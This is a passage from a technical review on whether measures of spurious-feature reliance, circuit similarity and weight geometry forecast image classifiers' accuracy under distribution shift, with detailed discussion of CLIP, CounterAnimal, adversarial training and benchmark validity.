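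$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} S_{ij}$$

Suppose the dog circuits in two domains have a similarity of 0.8 and the horse circuits 0.7, while the similarities between dog and horse circuits are 0.3 and 0.2. The score is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. It falls if the dog circuit changes between domains or if the dog and horse circuits become more alike.

They evaluated 48 models, combining four architectures, four training objectives and three forms of regularization. Each model trained on all domains but one, and the outcome was accuracy on the remaining domain. Their answer to the title's question is yes. The rank correlations with shifted accuracy were:

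| Forecast | Target data needed | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out training-domain data | None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between models | Unlabelled | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ATC | Unlabelled | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The Circuit Alignment Score improves on in-distribution accuracy by much more than DDB does. The correlation was between 0.91 and 0.95 even among models with the same architecture, so the score does more than separate weak architectures from strong ones. The practical gain is smaller for someone who can label some target data. On the cartoon domain of PACS, the best model was among the top five by Circuit Alignment Score and the top seven by in-distribution accuracy.

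Banerjee and colleagues also compared their Circuit Alignment Score with DDB on vision transformers. Their score had the higher rank correlation on all three benchmarks, including 0.91 versus 0.89 on PACS and 0.74 versus 0.63 on DomainNet, and it used no unlabelled target images.

The method depends heavily on several training domains. With only one, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52, lower than the correlation for in-distribution accuracy. Extracting the circuits requires training images and some additional training, although Banerjee and colleagues describe the score as a forecast from weights alone.

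They also prove that the score's ranking of models converges to the ranking by shifted accuracy as the number of sampled domains grows. The proof assumes that a model with higher shifted accuracy always has a higher average score, which is most of what one would want to know. It adds only that averaging over more domains makes the estimate more stable. The evidence for the assumption comes from the 48 models.

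The experiments need independent replication. The significance tests use ten permutations, so they can't give a p-value below about 0.09. VGG19 appears in the results but isn't one of the four listed architectures. The size of the gain over a baseline also depends on which models the researchers included. In-distribution accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 on PACS in these experiments and 0.88 in Peng and colleagues' study, the same as Circuit Alignment Score achieved. The two studies trained on different numbers of domains, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

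Circuit extraction is another source of error in circuit measures. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method that leaves unstable components out of a circuit. Between the original dataset and a shifted one, this method's circuits for the same class generally overlapped more than those from standard methods did. Part of the change measured with a standard method can therefore come from the extraction rather than the model.

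### Clusters of models in weight space

Fine-tuned copies of BERT pose a harder problem because they share an architecture, a starting point and nearly the same accuracy on MultiNLI. Juneja and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a way to sort them using their weights and ordinary test data. Given two copies with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they tested models along the straight line between them,

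$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The loss stayed low along the whole path between some pairs of models, but rose partway between others, even though the models at both ends were good. Grouping the models this way gave clusters with low loss between members and loss barriers between members and models outside the cluster.

The clusters matched the models' behavior on HANS. Models in one cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered collection of words, and models in the other used heuristics based on syntax.

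A barrier shows that two models differ but not which one is more robust. To forecast accuracy, someone still has to run at least one model from each cluster on a test such as HANS, and building that test required knowing the cue. After that, measuring barriers is enough to classify further copies. The approach works only for models whose weights correspond to each other, so it can't compare BERT with a different architecture.

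### Forecasting individual answers

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predict whether each output of a language model is correct. They first swap activations between inputs to locate causal variables, the intermediate quantities that the model computes when it solves a task properly. One of their methods checks whether the model is using these variables on a new input, and the other predicts correctness from the variables' values.

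Across tasks in symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following, both methods predicted correctness well on familiar inputs. On shifted inputs, they did better than methods using internal features with no known causal role. This supports choosing features by what they do in the computation rather than by what a probe can decode from them. Averaging the predictions over unlabelled target inputs would forecast accuracy on those inputs.

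This approach doesn't require naming a spurious cue, but it does require knowing the correct mechanism for the task. Researchers can specify that mechanism for a task such as copying a symbol, but not yet for one such as recognizing an otter.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) also ranks a language model's individual errors, using only the margin by which a small circuit from the model scores one allowed answer above the others. The median AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.894 for circuits from the paper's training method and 0.645 for equally small circuits from the original model. However, the full model's own margin would score exactly 1, because the experiment uses it to define errors. The result is therefore evidence that the small circuit is faithful to the model, but it gives no reason to forecast from a circuit instead of the model's output.

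### Coverage and diagnosis

A score that doesn't depend on a named cue can respond to failures that annotated features would miss. Peng and colleagues, for example, achieved gains on Camelyon17 without having to decide whether the models were reacting to stain color, scanner noise or something else.

The drawback is that a bad score has several possible causes and doesn't show how to fix the classifier. After finding that a bird feeder alone could trigger "hummingbird", Neuhaus and colleagues could collect photographs of feeders and correct the responsible components. A DDB of 0.5 would not have led them to either step. Circuit Alignment Score is somewhat more informative because its table of similarities shows which classes change between domains or become alike. On PACS, the table indicated confusion between dogs and horses and between guitars and people, but it didn't identify what the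 members of each pair have in common.

A model gets a good Circuit Alignment Score if its circuits stay the same across the training domains, so the score can miss a spurious cue that all those domains share. If otters appear in water in every photograph, painting and cartoon, the circuit that detects water will also stay the same, and the model will score well while relying on it. An annotator looking at the same model's features could notice the water immediately. Cue-free scores are therefore useful for deciding which models and classes to examine first, but if the training domains share an obvious background, the features are worth inspecting even when the scores look good.

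## Testing whether reliance scores forecast shifted accuracy

Researchers have compared geometry and circuit scores directly with in-distribution accuracy. The papers that introduced relative core sensitivity (RCS) and the spurious gap, which measure reliance on cues that people have identified, did not make this comparison. Most of the evidence on whether these two scores forecast accuracy under distribution shift comes from studies with other aims.

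### Designing a fair test

Researchers should settle every detail of the score before they see labels from the shifted data. That includes the noise level, the number of images at each end of a ranking and the layer used. If someone tried ten independent versions of a useless score on 42 models, the best would still show a correlation of about 0.25 with shifted accuracy, after controlling for in-distribution accuracy.

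The usual way to apply that control is a partial correlation. Let $r_{RS}$ be the correlation between the score and shifted accuracy, $r_{RA}$ the correlation between the score and in-distribution accuracy, and $r_{AS}$ the correlation between the two accuracies. Then

$$r_{RS\cdot A} = \frac{r_{RS} - r_{RA}\,r_{AS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RA}^2)(1-r_{AS}^2)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the correlation that the score would have with shifted accuracy merely because both follow in-distribution accuracy. Two invented cases show how much this can matter:

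| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score and shifted accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Score and in-distribution accuracy | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| In-distribution and shifted accuracy | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Partial correlation | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Variance explained by in-distribution accuracy | 84.64% | 36.00% |
| Variance explained by both together | 84.66% | 71.04% |

In the first case, the numerator is $0.70 - 0.69 = 0.01$, so the score adds almost nothing. In the second, it is $0.70 - 0.12 = 0.58$, and the score nearly doubles the explained variance. A correlation of 0.70 between a score and shifted accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the score improves the forecast unless the other two correlations are also known. Both accuracies should also be on the probit scale. If the trend is curved, a straight-line fit leaves a pattern in the errors, which a score can appear to explain just by tracking accuracy.

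Controlling for accuracy doesn't remove differences between families of models. If convolutional networks have a higher RCS than transformers and also do better on some shift, the score will correlate with shifted accuracy even if it can't tell one convolutional network from another. One remedy is to compare only models with the same architecture. Another is to give each family $f$ its own intercept:

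$$\Phi^{-1}(S_m) = a_{f(m)} + b\,\Phi^{-1}(A_m) + c\,R_m$$

If $c$ is reliably above zero for a score like RCS, where higher means less spurious reliance, the score helps rank models within a family. Forecasting accuracy for a new family is harder because nobody knows its intercept. To test such forecasts, researchers have to fit one shared intercept on some families and measure the errors on a family they left out.

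A good test also covers several shifts, including some for which the score should forecast accuracy poorly. A score for background reliance should forecast accuracy on photographs with unusual backgrounds better than accuracy on blurred photographs. If it forecasts both equally well, it is probably measuring the classifier's general quality.

These tests require many models. With 42 models, an observed partial correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.56. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats five ResNets as five independent pieces of evidence.

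### Conflicting results on CLIP

The scores conflict most visibly on CLIP. In the noise survey by Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, CLIP's transformers had the lowest RCS of all 42 models. The architecture can't be the whole reason, because CLIP's ResNets averaged only 0.25, well below ordinary ResNets. On the spuriosity rankings, however, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP did better on images without the spurious cues than the trend across models predicts. CLIP is also known for keeping its accuracy on ImageNet variants that lower other models' accuracy. A forecast based on RCS would have wrongly predicted that CLIP would do poorly on those shifts.

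Part of the conflict comes from flaws in RCS, which counts CLIP's ordinary mistakes on clean images against it. The trend line is also a problem, because it comes mostly from models trained on ImageNet, which isn't in-distribution data for zero-shot CLIP. Suppose that models trained on ImageNet score 75% on ImageNet and 60% on photographs of household objects, while CLIP scores 75% and 70%. CLIP's extra ten points may mean that it depends less on spurious cues, or that 75% understates how well it recognizes objects, since it never learned ImageNet's particular way of labelling them. Miller and colleagues found that pretrained networks return to the line after fine-tuning, which fits the second explanation.

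The two scores also cover different cues. A spuriosity ranking covers only cues that a surrogate learned from ImageNet, whereas the noise test corrupts everything around the object. If CLIP learned other cues from its captioned web images, the noise test could detect them but the ranking would miss them, so the two scores could differ without either being wrong.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi conjecture that classifying by comparison with text adds a new source of spurious reliance, which might explain where such cues come from. *From What to How* gives this some support. It reports over 220 cases in which a component of CLIP contributed unexpectedly strongly to a confident prediction. Besides ordinary visual cues, these cases involved ambiguous class names, compound names such as "Egyptian cat", and writing in the image.

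CLIP clearly uses the background on Waterbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. Each type of bird did better on its usual background, so the drops can't be due to one background making birds harder to see. CLIP looks reliant on the background when its accuracy is compared across these groups, but it looks robust compared with Sagawa and colleagues' standard ResNet-50, which was trained on the dataset's skewed backgrounds and had a lowest group accuracy of 60.0%, below CLIP's 70.1%.

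### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the usual benchmarks make CLIP look more robust than it is, because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They designed their own benchmark, CounterAnimal (which later papers also call CounterAnimals), around CLIP's weaknesses.

Researchers downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures and labelled each background by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background where accuracy was highest became the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was lowest became the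 "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these cues than CLIP is. The raw drops hardly show this. If we leave out the models that share an architecture or training set with the one used for selection, CLIP's drops range from 9.4 to 21.0 points. Those of ImageNet models range from 7.7 to 20.3. Comparing models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs is fairer:

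| CLIP model (training data) | Easy | Hard | Closest ImageNet model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 73.08% | 56.56% | VGG-11 | 73.37% | 56.12% |
| ViT-B/16 (LAION-2B) | 73.18% | 53.18% | VGG-11 | 73.37% | 56.12% |
| ViT-B/16 (DataComp-1B) | 80.36% | 64.24% | ViT-B/32 | 79.84% | 64.36% |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 82.23% | 66.27% | ResNet-101 | 81.76% | 68.18% |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.38% | 70.28% | ViT-B/16 | 84.97% | 74.98% |
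| ViT-L/14 (DataComp-1B) | 89.29% | 79.90% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.12% | 81.47% |

In these pairs, CLIP's accuracy on the hard photographs ranges from about equal to the ImageNet model's to almost 5 points lower. The claim still holds under this control, but the difference is modest, and the selection procedure can explain some of it. A photograph that is difficult for CLIP for any reason was more likely to end up in the hard group, and other CLIP models probably share some of those difficulties. Choosing the groups based on an ImageNet model's failures might make CLIP look more robust than the ImageNet models.

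The cause of the drops is also in doubt. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the background, the gaps barely changed from around 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and around 6 for a larger model. *Concept Regions Matter* attributes the drops to other factors, such as viewpoint and scale, and introduces COVAR, a synthetic benchmark that varies these factors for each type of object. CounterAnimal is good evidence that ImageNet-based benchmarks miss some of CLIP's failures, but weaker evidence that backgrounds cause them.

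Wang, Lin and colleagues also give two arguments that don't depend on these photographs. First, they prove that a simplified linear version of CLIP, given one core and one spurious feature, makes many errors on examples where the two conflict if the spurious feature is prominent and nearly always agrees with the caption in training. Second, they fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine classes, each with its own background color in 80% of the training images. Fine-tuning with CLIP's objective didn't protect against spurious reliance meaningfully better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, even when the captions named the background color. So CLIP's objective doesn't seem to prevent spurious reliance, and its robustness on ImageNet variants probably comes from its training data.

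A CLIP model's training data seem to affect the size of its accuracy drop. For ViT-L/14, replacing LAION-2B with the more carefully filtered DataComp-1B reduced the drop from 16.0 to 9.4 points, but a larger training set alone didn't reliably help. Larger models also had smaller drops. *From What to How* likewise found that larger CLIP models were better at telling real members of a class from spurious distractors.

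CLIP is above the trend on many ImageNet variants but slightly below it on CounterAnimal. A single reliance score can't forecast both results, because it gives each model only one value. A separate score for each cue could, if the forecaster also knew which cues would change in the new data.

### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training changes both a model's reliance on spurious features and its accuracy on natural shifts, so it allows a more direct comparison of the two. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) give a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to increase this reliance, then test whether it does.

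They analyze a linear model that predicts a number from core and spurious features. The true answer depends only on the core features. An adversary may change the features by up to $\varepsilon$, and training minimizes the squared error after the worst such change. They show that this is equivalent to minimizing

$$L(\theta) = \left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2$$

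where $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the model's errors without an attack. Training therefore has to trade accuracy against the size of the weights, and how it measures that size depends on the attack. If the adversary has a limit on the sum of its changes ($\ell_1$), the size is the largest weight. If the limit is on the length of the change as a vector ($\ell_2$), it is the length of the weight vector. If the limit is on the largest single change ($\ell_\infty$), it is the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs.

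Suppose, to simplify, that one core and one spurious feature always have the same value in the training data. Any weights that add up to 1 then predict equally well:

| Weights (core, spurious) | Size under $\ell_1$ attack | Size under $\ell_2$ attack | Size under $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

Splitting the weight between the features makes the model harder to attack under the first two limits, because the adversary has to spread its changes over both. Splitting doesn't help under the third. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a spurious weight of 1/3 has the same effect as a core weight of 1. The size under the $\ell_\infty$ attack then falls from 1 to 0.33, so training favors the spurious feature. In simulations, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found the same pattern with features only partly correlated.

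They then evaluated 20 adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, covering two architectures, two kinds of limit on the adversarial perturbations and five attack strengths. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur to ImageNet photographs, which leaves the link between objects and backgrounds intact. ObjectNet contains household objects photographed in people's homes against unusual backgrounds and at unusual rotations and viewpoints. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was about the same for all the models, but the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for the adversarially trained ones. The paper concludes that adversarial training harms accuracy under a shift, beyond its effect on ImageNet accuracy, only when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

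This is the right kind of contrast between shifts, but a ratio doesn't fully control for in-distribution accuracy. Suppose the trend for ObjectNet is $\Phi^{-1}(S) = 0.9\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - 1$. On this line, a model with 76% ImageNet accuracy would score 35.8% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 47%, and a model with 58% would score 20.7%, a ratio of 36%. Both models follow the trend, so the lower ratio doesn't indicate an unusual weakness. Adversarially trained models are less accurate on ImageNet, so they could have lower ratios for this reason alone. The steady ratio on ImageNet-C doesn't rule this out, because adversarial training may make a model more tolerant of noise and blur, which would offset the effect. ObjectNet's rotations and viewpoints also change how the object looks, so models may fail on it without relying on backgrounds.

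Four other metrics measure spurious reliance more directly. One, the background gap, uses ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. The gap is the classifier's accuracy when the backgrounds come from other images of the same class minus its accuracy when the backgrounds are random.

| Measurement | $\ell_2$ training | $\ell_\infty$ training |
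|---|---|---|
| RCS | Falls as attacks get stronger | No such fall |
| Relative foreground sensitivity on RIVAL10 | Falls | Falls |
| Larger ImageNet-9 background gap than standard training | 9 of 10 models | 5 of 10 models |
| Larger Waterbirds gap than standard training | 10 of 10 models | 6 of 10 models |

RCS drops under the kind of training that consistently widens the background gaps and not under the other kind, whereas relative foreground sensitivity drops under both. This is the best evidence that RCS forecasts a change in behavior under a background shift, but it is thin, because it consists of one correct distinction between two groups of closely related ResNets.

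The comparison also looks a lot like the first invented case. Stronger adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which can reduce both RCS and accuracy on shifted data. The background gaps have the same problem. The strongest $\ell_2$ training raised the relative background gap of a ResNet-50 from 9.7% to 18.9%, but a less accurate model tends to have a larger gap anyway. The main results include no regression that separates these effects.

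Another experiment shows that a cue that hurts a classifier on one kind of test can help it on another. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tinted most CIFAR-10 images in five classes faintly red and most in the other five faintly green. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class withstood adversarial attacks better, as long as the test images kept the same link. A forecaster who counted reliance on the tint as a weakness would have ranked the networks in the wrong order on this test.

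### Transformers on swapped backgrounds

In Singla, Moayeri and Feizi's noise survey, transformers had a much lower average RCS than convolutional networks, which implies that they should lose more accuracy when backgrounds change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, found the opposite on ImageNet-9. DeiT transformers had smaller background gaps than BiT, a convolutional network based on ResNet-50, and pasting in a background from a wrong class led them to misclassify fewer images.

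This doesn't settle which type of network relies more on backgrounds. DeiT uses heavy data augmentation, which means training on strongly altered copies of each image. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi speculate that such alterations often damage the object and so teach a model to use the object's surroundings. Their results suggest that the training method matters as much as the architecture. Among models first trained on unlabelled images with the MoCo or DINO method, transformers and ResNets had similar RCS values.

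Zhang and colleagues partly checked for this by training a second BiT with DeiT's augmentation. The new version was more accurate on images with changed backgrounds, and its accuracy fell less from its level on ordinary images. But it also had a larger accuracy gap between images with backgrounds from the right class and images with random ones, so by that measure it relied more on helpful backgrounds. Augmentation had apparently improved its recognition of objects enough to outweigh the harm from this extra reliance. Because reliance on a cue is only one influence on shifted accuracy, a valid measure of reliance can still be wrong about which of two models will be more accurate under the shift.

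### Three biases across 48 ResNet-50 models

The most careful test of a similar idea is Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*. They compared 48 models with the same ResNet-50 architecture and no outside training data, which differed only in how they had trained. On each model, they measured three ways in which networks differ from human vision:

- **Shape bias.** Some images combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. Shape bias is the share of correct answers that follow the shape. People average 0.96, and most networks are far lower.
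- **Spectral bias.** This is a model's accuracy on images containing only coarse patterns (low frequencies) or only fine detail (high frequencies), divided by its ordinary accuracy.
- **Critical band.** This is the range of pattern sizes in which added noise hurts recognition. It is wider for networks than for people.

They then calculated rank correlations between these biases and accuracy on four groups of benchmarks: ordinary ImageNet images, corrupted or naturally difficult images, sketches and other artistic renderings, and adversarial attacks.

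No bias forecast all four. A stronger shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary images, and among models without adversarial training it correlated only with accuracy on the artistic images, and only moderately. Across all the models, low-frequency bias correlated meaningfully only with resistance to attacks. High-frequency bias did best, correlating moderately to strongly with everything except resistance to attacks, with which it correlated negatively. These correlations are odd, because even the model with the strongest high-frequency bias recognized only 9% of the high-frequency images on average. Gavrikov and Keuper worry that the correlations may reflect shortcuts in the datasets.

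Ordinary ImageNet accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with the other benchmarks, excluding adversarial attacks and one set of stylized images. Because the study didn't control for ImageNet accuracy, we can't tell whether high-frequency bias would improve a forecast based on ImageNet accuracy alone.

These results are only indirect evidence about neural-feature scores. All three biases are measured from a model's outputs, and none concerns a cue that is spurious for a particular class. Texture, for example, can be a core feature, as stripes are for zebras. The study also tests whether one bias can explain every kind of generalization. A reliance score doesn't have to do that much, since RCS would still be useful if it forecast accuracy only on unusual backgrounds.

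The lesson that a correlation can depend on which models a study includes applies more fully. Many correlations from earlier work disappeared once all the models had the same architecture. Others held among adversarially trained models but weakened or reversed among the rest. RCS comparisons across ResNets, transformers and CLIP could have the same problem.

Like noise tests, saliency maps divide an image into relevant and irrelevant regions, in their case by estimating how much each pixel influenced a prediction. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2021), Viviano and colleagues used masks of the relevant region to train networks to ignore everything else. This could improve accuracy under a shift, but the networks whose saliency maps moved toward the relevant region weren't consistently the ones that generalized better. Noise tests have an advantage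 over saliency maps because they measure the effect of changing the image. But both methods assume that the cause of poor generalization lies in a particular part of the image, and these results suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

### Whether the benchmarks agree

Testing a forecast also requires a trustworthy measure of accuracy under shift. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that benchmarks for spurious correlations disagree substantially, with the best methods on one doing poorly on another. They set out three requirements for a meaningful benchmark and concluded that some existing benchmarks fail to measure how well a method works. They advise practitioners to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

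They compared training methods rather than reliance scores, but their finding applies to scores in much the same way. If worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on CelebA rank a set of models differently, no single score can forecast both rankings well. A score's success on one benchmark is then weak evidence that it will work on another. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, a researcher who tested only on Waterbirds would have recommended difference of confidences, which failed on CheXpert.

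Benchmarks can disagree without being faulty, because a model can depend on backgrounds without depending on gender. There's no reason to expect a background score to forecast accuracy on blond men. Bell and colleagues' advice also applies to scores, which should be validated on a shift that changes the same kind of cue as the shift expected in use.

### RCS and in-distribution accuracy in one regression

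Neither the noise-test papers nor *Spuriosity Rankings* regresses accuracy on an external shift on RCS or the spurious gap together with in-distribution accuracy. A rough version is possible for RCS, because nine models appear by name in both the noise survey and CounterAnimal. Accuracy on the easy photographs can stand in for in-distribution accuracy:

| Model | RCS | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
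| ResNet-18 | 0.42 | 74.36% | 56.07% |
| ResNet-34 | 0.57 | 78.31% | 61.01% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 81.44% | 66.07% |
| VGG-19 | 0.48 | 77.84% | 61.74% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.18 | 79.84% | 64.36% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.27 | 84.97% | 74.98% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 0.22 | 64.27% | 45.15% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.12 | 69.13% | 45.62% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.14 | 73.08% | 56.56% |

On the probit scale, easy and hard accuracy have a correlation of 0.98 across the nine models. RCS and hard accuracy have a correlation of 0.34, but this falls to −0.49 without the three CLIP models, so the positive sign comes entirely from the difference between CLIP and the other models. A useful RCS would have a positive partial correlation with hard accuracy after controlling for easy accuracy, but the partial correlation is −0.23 for all nine models and −0.41 for the six ImageNet models.

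With nine models, the 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from about −0.8 to 0.6. The two studies also took most of their ImageNet models from different software libraries, so models with the same name may have been trained differently. For these reasons, the figures aren't evidence that RCS fails. They do show that on a benchmark like this one, in-distribution accuracy leaves little variation in shifted accuracy for another score to explain, and that three models from one family can easily reverse the sign of a correlation.
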